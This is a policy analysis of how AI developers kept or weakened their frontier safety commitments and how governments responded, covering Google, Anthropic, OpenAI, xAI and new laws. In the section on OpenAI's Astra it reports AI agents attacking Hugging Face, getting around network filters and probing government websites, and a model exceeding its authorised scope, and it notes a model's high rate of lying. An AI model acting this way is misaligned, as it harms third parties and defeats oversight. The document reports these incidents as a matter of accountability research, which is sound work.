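Companies have kept some of the promises in their frameworks and loosened others. Google released a leading model without a safety report, and four prominent signatories weakened their promises to pause. In several disputes a company and its critics read the same rule differently, and nobody had the authority to decide between them. The best evidence that a framework can restrain the company that wrote it is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to limit access to part of its strongest model's abilities after the model reached the top level on OpenAI's own scale.

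### Gemini 2.5 Pro

On 25 March 2025, six weeks after the Paris summit, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time. It did not publish a *model card*, a document that describes what a model can do and how its developer tested it for safety. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the report had still not appeared. The spokesperson had also not answered their questions about whether the British or American safety institute had examined the model.

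Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, gave TechCrunch a different explanation on 3 April. She said Google regarded this as an "experimental" release to collect feedback and would publish a model card at the full launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. The card was short (TIME counted eight pages, Fortune six) and said little about safety. *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) quoted a governance expert who called it "meager" and "worrisome". On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with the results of specific tests. This one mentioned "third-party external testers" but did not name them.

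One result makes the delay look worse. According to Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Google wrote that the model had passed its "early warning alert threshold" for help with serious cyber attacks. An alert does not mean that a model has reached one of Google DeepMind's critical capability levels, and Google judged that the model had not become dangerous. But the public had been using it for at least three weeks, and probably a month, before outsiders could learn that it had passed the alert threshold.

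In the April card, Google had also promised further reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", including one "coming soon". By 9 May it had removed that sentence from the card's introduction. Google may have considered the 28 April results to be the report that was "coming soon", but it also removed the promise of regular ones. It kept a policy of publishing one detailed technical report per model family, after the models became generally available. It published a longer report on Gemini 2.5 in late June.

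### The parliamentarians' letter

PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, took up the case. Its volunteers emailed their members of parliament, and on 29 August 2025 the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, signed by 60 British parliamentarians. The signatories included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, who campaigns on digital rights. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now has 63 signatories, including members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

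The signatories accused Google DeepMind of a "failure to honour" the Commitments. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to set a timetable for its safety reports, and to say which agencies and outside experts tested each released model and when. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that other companies had apparently broken promises too, and that his group picked Google because DeepMind is based in London.

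Google DeepMind replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments". It said that UK AISI and other outside testers, including Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested Gemini 2.5. But it told TIME that it had given UK AISI the model only after the release on 25 March.

The Seoul summit took place in May 2024, but TIME's report on the letter and Fortune's (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*) both date it to February.

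### Which paragraphs were at issue?

The letter's signatories relied mainly on paragraph VIII, though the case also touches paragraphs I and VII.

Paragraph I requires a risk assessment before deployment. Google said it had done one, and its critics have not shown otherwise. Under the paragraph, companies should consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", and Britain is not Google's home government, so the Commitments gave UK AISI no right to see the model early. UK AISI had a better claim to early access under the separate agreement at Bletchley Park. Even PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* alleges only that Google violated the "spirit" of paragraph I. The late access was still a loss for UK AISI, because an institute that receives a model after the public does cannot influence the decision to release it.

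Paragraph VII calls for public transparency about how a company carries out the earlier paragraphs, and the preamble adds a promise to "publicly report" what models can do. Neither sets a deadline, so Google could say that it reported in April, and more fully in June. If that counts as compliance, a company could also wait to report until nobody used the model any more, which can't be what the drafters intended. The White House commitments Google accepted in July 2023 were firmer on timing. According to Nolan and Kahn, companies promised a report for every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art.

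The case that Google breached paragraph VIII is much stronger. Google had promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing its models. Its first model card did not mention any outside testers, and its second mentioned them without naming them. Google disclosed the names, and UK AISI's involvement, five months after the release, when it answered a journalist. Google could argue that paragraph VIII asks for a general description of its process rather than a list for each model, and the wording on AGORA allows that reading. But it had been asked directly about this model and had not replied. On an ordinary reading, Google was in breach of paragraph VIII from the spring until August, when it partly corrected the breach.

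Like Google, OpenAI and Meta published reports that were late or thin. OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool for online research, 22 days after releasing the product. Nolan found Meta's card for its Llama 4 model about as brief as Google's. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model" because its own o3 and o4-mini did better on many tests. This reasoning seems to let a company release its second-best model without a safety report, even though millions of people may be using it.

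*AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a similar dispute from February 2026. Its author, Gallagher, writes for The Midas Project, which made several of the accusations she covers. On 12 February Google released a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told The Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further tests before launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model. If so, users had a frontier model for seven days while Google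 cited tests of its predecessor, although Google may well have tested the new one privately.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

In these cases the company left its written promise alone and critics asked whether it had kept it. Companies also changed the promises themselves.

In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI allowed itself to release only models "with a post-mitigation score of 'medium' or below". The April 2025 version replaced that ceiling with OpenAI's own judgement that its safeguards are sufficient. It also added the clause that Stelling and colleagues criticised, under which OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

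OpenAI argues that its own safeguards prevent less harm once a rival has made a dangerous system available. Under its own conditions, it must first confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the clause narrower than critics' summaries suggest, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have invoked it so far. But being safer than the least careful competitor is a low standard, and OpenAI would decide whether it had met the conditions.

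### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its protections fell behind what its models could do, regardless of what other companies did. It dropped this promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

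Gallagher sets out two reasons that people at Anthropic gave. One came from Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, who told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". METR had proposed an exception for this same worry in 2023.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave the more interesting reason. He wrote that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". When a positive test result would force a ruinous slowdown, a company's staff have a strong motive to find the result negative. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made any unreasonable calls under this pressure. If he is right about the pressure, though, the fault lies at least as much in letting a company judge its own tests as in the promise to pause. An outside judge would not share the motive, but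 Anthropic could not appoint one for the whole industry, so it dropped the promise to pause instead.

In July 2024, two months after Seoul, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". They expected investors, who pay for training runs costing billions of dollars, to push even safety-minded companies to do this.

In exchange, according to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic now publishes a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and its reasons for continuing to develop and deploy them, subject to review by independent outsiders. This is more than most signatories have done to meet paragraphs VII and VIII.

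Anthropic also split its promises between two documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's SB 53, and it kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of best practice. Gallagher calls the compliance framework significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations. Anthropic says the framework explains its approach to mitigations, which doesn't contradict her complaint. The company lists both documents under its Seoul commitments, but the one with legal force is less detailed and commits it to less.

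### Paragraph IV or the right to revise?

Anthropic's new policy sets the promise to stop in paragraph IV against the right to revise in the preamble.

Anthropic can say that it used that right properly, since it published the new policy and its leaders explained the change at some length.

The argument against Anthropic is that the preamble lets a company change only how it manages risks. Choosing a different test or threshold plainly qualifies. But if a company goes ahead with a model because a competitor is close behind, even though it can't contain the model's risks, that is hard to describe as another way of managing them. The preamble also gives the evolving science as the ground for revision, whereas Kaplan and Karnofsky appealed mainly to competition and the pressure on staff.

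The second argument seems stronger. A company may rewrite its framework as often as it likes, but doing so doesn't withdraw the promise it made in paragraph IV to two governments and the public. Anthropic still describes itself as "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, including Seoul. On this reading, it is still bound by a promise that its policy no longer contains in full.

Gallagher criticizes the rule, which is different from showing that Anthropic broke its promise. She names no model that the company built or released after concluding that it could not contain the risk. In May 2025, under the older version of the rule, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Nobody can know whether Anthropic would have paused if those protections had not been ready.

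### The wider pattern

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers thought that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid on its pause commitments. One reviewer described Anthropic's new position as a "consideration" of a pause, contingent on competitors, and judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

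The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. One indicator is adherence to the Seoul Commitments. It relied mostly on public documents, and five of the companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts then graded companies in the areas they knew best, against absolute standards, and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades. Seven of the nine companies had signed in Seoul:

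| Signatory | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Had published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | Yes |
| Mistral AI | F | F | No |

So two of the original sixteen that had missed the Paris deadline, Mistral and Zhipu.ai, still had no framework two years after signing.

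The grades deserve some caution. The institute can't check what companies tell it, and it admits it struggles to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. It grades OpenAI C+ in its text but C in its table. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. A panel less worried about those risks would probably have given higher marks. The finding about pauses depends less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare the old frameworks with the new.

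Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It told Axios that businesses using its models can build in the controls their circumstances require, and that open models anyone can examine are a check on "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else". The second point has some force, because outsiders have found it hard to learn how Google tested Gemini. But customers who can add safeguards can also remove them, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to add any. Openness also doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework, since Meta published one after releasing the weights of its Llama models.

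The institute also found evidence about paragraph I, which covers assessing risks before deployment. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to its internal use of a model, and it said that outsiders had finished only after "some period of broad internal use". If internal use counts as deployment, OpenAI deployed the model before it had all the results. Singling out OpenAI is a little unfair, because the other companies did not disclose whether they had done the same.

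### GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes this classification as a precaution.

The Midas Project believes that classification required OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment, in which the model itself pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the introduction to its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

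OpenAI answered that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It said it had meant these safeguards to apply only when a model also showed long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without human help. It also said it had no robust way to test for that ability. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, both concluded that the rule was not ambiguous.

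OpenAI presumably knows best what it meant, but its defence has two weaknesses. First, it makes a safeguard depend on a model ability that the company can't reliably measure, so the safeguard might never be required. OpenAI had dealt with uncertainty about the model's cyber abilities by assuming the worst, and it could have done the same with autonomy. Second, the signatories promised in paragraph IV to have "explicit processes" for a model that reaches a threshold. If OpenAI's own staff found the rule ambiguous when they first had to apply it, the process was not explicit enough. OpenAI may therefore have followed its framework as it understood it and still have fallen short of the Seoul text.

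xAI had an easier rule to apply, its 50% limit on lying in the MASK benchmark. A week after publishing that limit in August 2025, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI said that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is, if anything, greater when it acts on a computer by itself. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it falls below the limit only as a rate of lying.) Of all the cases here, Grok Code Fast 1 comes closest to a plain breach of a company's own threshold, since the number was clear and the exemption came afterwards.

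### OpenAI holds back two models

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its "Critical" level for the first time. At that level, it must halt development until it has specified safeguards. A separate event had already alarmed the company. On 20 July, it found that a swarm of its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities earlier that month. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes the incident.

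| 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reported reason or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra that did not meet stronger controls | It could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber attacks |
| 18 August | Announced a two-week pause in part of its training, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | The pause followed the Hugging Face attack |
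| 1 to 3 September | Declared Astra Critical, limited its full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and began to release it | The framework's threshold |
| By 25 September | Paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Agents had got around network controls or probed government websites |
| Reported 28 September | Shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

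*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (Reuters, August 2026) reported the first of these decisions, and *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, September 2026) described much of what followed.

The restrictions on Astra are the clearest case of a framework threshold affecting a release. OpenAI used a category it had defined in advance, acted while still unsure, and withheld Astra's most marketable hacking abilities from most customers. Axios (September 2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that only a small group of testers would have them. OpenAI also declared that its model had the dangerous capability, which is the opposite of what Karnofsky feared.

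Even so, the threshold was probably not the only cause. Agents that can break into a real company are good evidence of advanced cyber abilities, so the attack may have influenced the classification as well as the training pauses. OpenAI also began releasing Astra two days after declaring it Critical. The release was consistent with its framework only if it had already specified safeguards good enough for that level, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were. It seems to have worked out the safeguards during August and made the declaration when they were ready. A company that follows that order may never have to announce a formal halt, although OpenAI did stop some of the work.

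UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model completed an unrequested simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). These results are weak evidence of how the released version behaves with its filters on, but they suggest that the tendency to exceed instructions was growing.

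OpenAI's training pause in late September looks like a response to incidents, though accounts differ over which ones. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) connected it with an agent that got past network filters on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press pointed to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Neither report said the pause came because a model had crossed a capability threshold.

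GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) gives the model's behaviour as the reason, but OpenAI's thresholds are mostly about what a model is able to do. The company may have concluded that no safeguard could make up for a model that ignored its limits, which would be close to the reasoning in paragraph IV. It also had other reasons to be careful by then. A senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly agreed with Dario Amodei of Anthropic that the industry needed to "pace the frontier". Nothing OpenAI has published shows how much of the decision was due to this pressure and how much to the tests.

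## What did governments do after the signing?

Britain helped companies write their frameworks, but when members of parliament asked whether Google had met its commitments with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ministers did not say. The governments had also promised shared risk thresholds, but in 2026 a parliamentary committee still listed these among the things Britain lacked. South Korea, the European Union, California and New York adopted binding rules for the most powerful models. Britain promised its own law in 2024 but had not passed one by December 2026.

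### Help with the frameworks

In September 2024 Britain announced a conference in San Francisco, where signatories and researchers would discuss how to put the Commitments into practice. The UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* gave the dates as 21 and 22 November, less than three months before the frameworks were due. UK AISI organised the event with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute.

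UK AISI's call for conference submissions, *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*, covered the Commitments almost paragraph by paragraph. The organisers invited companies to present draft frameworks for comment. They asked how companies defined their thresholds, how anyone could check that a threshold was adequate, and what access outside testers were getting. They also asked what would help a company that had no framework or frontier model yet, so they evidently knew that some signatories were at an early stage.

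One of the conference questions was "Who should set thresholds and why?" The Commitments had already left that decision to each company. UK AISI raised the question again with the companies that benefited from this arrangement, but the conference had no power to change it.

The event was closed to the public. Someone used Britain's freedom of information law to ask who would attend and how the organisers had chosen them, and got a fuller answer on the second attempt. *Response* (2024), from Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, described a conference "primarily held for signatories", with room for 90 people. The ministry also listed more than forty other organisations whose researchers it had invited, though it mistakenly called them signatories. They included METR and the Ada Lovelace Institute, whose staff had criticised the Commitments, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the EU AI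 Office. None of the organisations listed was South Korean, although Naver and Samsung qualified to attend as signatories.

UK AISI's written guidance came later, in *Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025). The paper divided a good framework into three parts: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance. It summarised current thinking among companies, governments and researchers, and was meant as a starting point for discussion. It therefore gave companies ideas but did not give UK AISI a standard that a company could fail.

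They submitted the 38-page paper on 5 February 2025, five days before the Paris summit opened. Companies that met the deadline must have nearly finished their frameworks by then. Unless UK AISI had shared earlier drafts or given the same advice in San Francisco, the paper can't have had much effect on those first frameworks, though companies could use it for revisions.

South Korea opened an AI safety institute on 27 November 2024, as Yoon had promised at the summit. The Commitments named companies' home governments as possible advisers on their thresholds, which for Naver and Samsung meant South Korea. The two companies' frameworks show little sign of such advice. Naver's has no capability thresholds, according to METR, and Samsung's is about AI on consumer devices.

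### Questions about Google

Members of parliament began asking about Google's compliance in June 2025, three months after it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. One asked whether the technology secretary would discuss the matter with the company. In the reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), junior minister Feryal Clark wrote that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". She said that UK AISI was in discussions with all the major developers about their frameworks.

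Clark also welcomed Google's latest framework for its attention to deception by AI models, and the company's plan to publish *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. These comments were about the quality of the written policy, but the question was whether Google was keeping its promises.

On 7 July Clark answered a second question, about the government's assessment of Google's compliance in the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro. She repeated her previous answer word for word, according to Parallel Parliament, and did not mention the model. That day she also answered a question about what the government was doing to make sure that every signatory honoured the Commitments. Her reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), repeated the sentences about expectations and discussions. She did not refer to a compliance report, or to any consequence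 for a company that fell short, in any of the three answers.

The government may have pressed Google harder in private. It had reason to avoid a public quarrel, because UK AISI has no legal right to examine a company's models. Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, a summary of a later parliamentary report, notes that the institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation. If ministers accused a company of breaking its word, it might stop cooperating, and UK AISI would learn less about its models. British officials were therefore poorly placed to judge the companies in public.

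In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI their newest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, declined to give a "running commentary" on testing. Confidentiality may have been a condition of the access. But paragraph VIII asks companies to explain how governments take part in assessing their models, and the government would not supply that information when a company had left it out.

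Outsiders kept the public score. METR recorded who had published, while The Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute graded the results.

### The thresholds that ministers promised

The day after the companies signed, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed to the Seoul Ministerial Statement. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society "to identify thresholds" at which a model's risks would be severe without appropriate mitigations. Their "ambition" was to produce proposals before the Paris summit.

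These thresholds would have marked severe risks, meaning those that need mitigation, rather than intolerable ones. Michelle Donelan, Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government release that day that companies would establish the thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". Even if the ministers had succeeded completely, each company would still have decided how much risk to accept once its safeguards were in place. But shared thresholds would have stopped a company from avoiding extra safeguards by choosing a more convenient definition of severe risk.

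The ministers named only two kinds of ability that could pose severe risks. A model might "meaningfully assist" non-state actors in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They did not name cyber attacks, which OpenAI's framework already covered, and they gave no test for when assistance becomes meaningful. OpenAI's current threshold for biological weapons also uses the word "meaningful" without such a test.

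The governments also listed other factors that might count in a risk assessment, such as a model's safeguards, its foreseeable misuse and the number of people it reaches. Reach matters because a dangerous ability poses a greater risk in a product with millions of users. But considering these factors makes a common threshold harder to write, because two models with the same abilities could pose different risks.

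By September 2024, UK AISI was asking conference guests who should set thresholds, which suggests that the governments had not settled much among themselves. The leaders' statement at Paris contained no shared thresholds. In 2026 a parliamentary committee's report, as summarised by the Society for Computers & Law, put "missing definitions of unacceptable harms and risk thresholds" first among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. Britain had presumably not agreed a threshold with 26 other states, or it would have been using it.

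### Paris and New Delhi

At Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU *welcomed* their own statement on safety science but only *noted* the companies' Commitments, according to the text on the Australian government site. Governments choose between these words carefully in diplomatic documents, where noting something is a weaker response than welcoming it.

At the Paris summit of 10 and 11 February 2025, about sixty countries, including France, China, India and South Korea, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement did not mention which companies had published frameworks or which had missed the deadline.

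On the day the frameworks fell due, Britain, one of the two governments that had arranged the Commitments, declined to sign the summit's statement. A spokesperson said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal well enough with national security. The United States, home to most of the companies that had signed the Commitments, did not sign the statement either. Vice-President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

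India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where companies made a separate set of voluntary promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments. They agreed to share anonymised information about how people use AI, which could help governments anticipate effects on jobs. They also agreed to improve the testing of their models in different languages and cultures, which matters in a country with dozens of major languages. Neither promise deals with severe risk, or with what a company should do when a model becomes too dangerous.

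The New Delhi promises therefore did not replace the Seoul Commitments, which have no expiry date. The Commitments did need a new deadline for the signatories that had missed the first one, but the New Delhi promises did not set one.

### Four sets of binding rules

A law that resembles the Commitments may not have been influenced by them, because companies, METR and the British government had all described safety frameworks before Seoul. The dates and the lawmakers' own explanations are better evidence of where a rule came from than similarity is. The table compares the rules that apply to the most powerful models.

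| | Who is covered | Main duty | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Developers of advanced systems that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train | Assess and reduce risks, prepare for incidents and report to the science ministry | 30 million won (about $20,000) | January 2026 |
| European Union: AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and mitigate systemic risks; the code explains how | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, with fines a year later |
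| California: SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York: RAISE Act | Much the same companies as SB 53 | Publish a framework, follow it and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | January 2027 |

An operation here is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, during training. A model that took 10²⁶ operations to train will always meet a threshold fixed at that number. This avoids a flaw in the Seoul definition of frontier AI, under which a dangerous model can drop out of the Commitments as soon as better ones appear.

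But a count of operations can miss a capable model whose developer trained it efficiently. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six times the number of parameters active for each piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces of text in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, the inexpensive Chinese model that worried Pistillo, has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, which gives:

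6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the others, although the model outscored leading American models on several tests. The European Commission can still designate a model below its threshold as a systemic risk.

#### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, seven months after the summit. The act requires developers of the largest systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and to have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents. They must report the results to the science ministry but do not have to publish a framework.

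The duty to manage risk throughout a system's life resembles paragraph I of the Commitments. South Korea had been trying to pass an AI law before the summit, so the summit cannot have started that effort, though hosting it may have helped to get the law finished. Only the drafting history of the safety clause could show whether legislators took it from the Commitments.

The fine of 30 million won is trivial for a company like Samsung. A company risks it for disobeying an order to correct a violation, rather than for a poor risk assessment itself, and the government said it would hold off on fines for at least a year. The more important change may be that large foreign providers have to appoint a representative in South Korea, which gives the government someone to send orders to. As a host in 2024, the country had no formal role towards American signatories.

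#### The European Union

EU governments gave final approval to the AI Act on 21 May 2024, the same day the companies signed the Commitments, so the act's core duties for powerful models can't have come from the Commitments. Those duties require providers to test the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Code of Practice, which explains how to meet those duties, is more likely to show the influence of the Seoul commitments because its drafters finished it in July 2025, after the companies had signed. A company that follows the code writes a framework with measurable tiers of risk and decides in advance what would make a risk acceptable. It may keep developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. This condition is the closest counterpart to paragraph IV in any of these rules. The company judges the risks first,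 but it sends its framework and its reports on each model to the EU AI Office, and the Commission can question them and impose fines.

Some evidence connects the code with Seoul. The AI Act required the AI Office to take account of "international approaches", which would include work like the Commitments, when it organised the drafting of codes. DSIT also listed the office among the bodies invited to the San Francisco conference, held while the code was being prepared, where officials could discuss the Commitments with the companies. Some influence is therefore likely, but this evidence does not show which passages of the code came from Seoul and which came from frameworks that already existed.

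Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but the underlying duties are mandatory. Meta refused to sign and must show in some other way that it complies with the act, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral signed, although it had never published the framework it promised in Seoul. As a French company, it has obvious reasons to take European law more seriously than a pledge without a penalty. But the code generally requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these help to reduce a systemic risk, so Mistral could give the AI Office a full framework without publishing anything.

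#### California

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, comes closest to making the main Seoul promise compulsory. A large developer must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it sets thresholds, chooses mitigations, uses outside evaluators and protects unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover risks from a model's use inside the company, which the Commitments do not mention. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

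Legislators wrote in the law itself that major developers had already adopted published frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public. This is good evidence that the law built on voluntary frameworks, which the Commitments had helped to make more common. It doesn't directly show that the law built on Seoul, since the legislators credited the industry's practice and did not name the summit.

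Similar wording does not settle the question either. The phrase "unreleased model weights" appears in both SB 53 and the Commitments, but companies had already used it in their July 2023 promises to the White House. California could have taken it from the Commitments, those earlier promises, or a company's framework.

Like the Seoul commitments, SB 53 leaves the most important decision, when to stop developing a dangerous model, to the companies. The state sets no capability thresholds and does not order companies to stop. If a company breaks a promise in its framework to stop at a certain point, the state attorney general can seek a fine. But the company can amend the framework first, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within thirty days. Companies also have an incentive to make vague promises, which are harder to break. The thinner compliance framework that Anthropic wrote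 for SB 53 is consistent with that incentive.

#### New York

New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have made part of the Seoul promise to stop legally binding, and a court could have decided whether a risk was unreasonable.

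Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and removed the prohibition. She presented the result as building on California's framework, so any influence from Seoul probably reached New York through California. The act gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with fifteen days in California, and sets up an office to oversee them. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

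### The White House Accord

The US federal government returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that each company agreed to maintain internal controls, appoint an external auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

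All six companies had also signed the Seoul Commitments. Five other American signatories, including Amazon and Microsoft, were not part of the accord. The accord is another case of brokered self-regulation, but this time the broker was the companies' home government, which could pass laws or withhold contracts if they broke their commitments. Neither Britain nor South Korea had that leverage over them in 2024.

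The promised external auditor could fill a gap in the Seoul text, which left out external verification. How much an auditor adds will depend on the standard the auditor applies. An auditor who checked whether OpenAI followed its own framework might have settled the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, but could do little about a threshold that was set too high unless the job included judging the threshold.

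### Britain's missing bill

Britain had intended to go further. The Labour Party, which won the general election six weeks after the Seoul summit, had promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for legislation. That November, technology secretary Peter Kyle told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make companies' voluntary agreements legally binding. He seems to have been thinking mainly of the agreements on testing, but his statement was the clearest sign from either host government that it meant to turn such promises into law.

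Pressure to act grew after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan, by then the AI minister attending Cabinet. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were enough or was considering statutory requirements. She also asked what rules there were for reporting such incidents.

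Narayan was sceptical about a new bill. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that he claimed Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier language model there. He therefore did not plan to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

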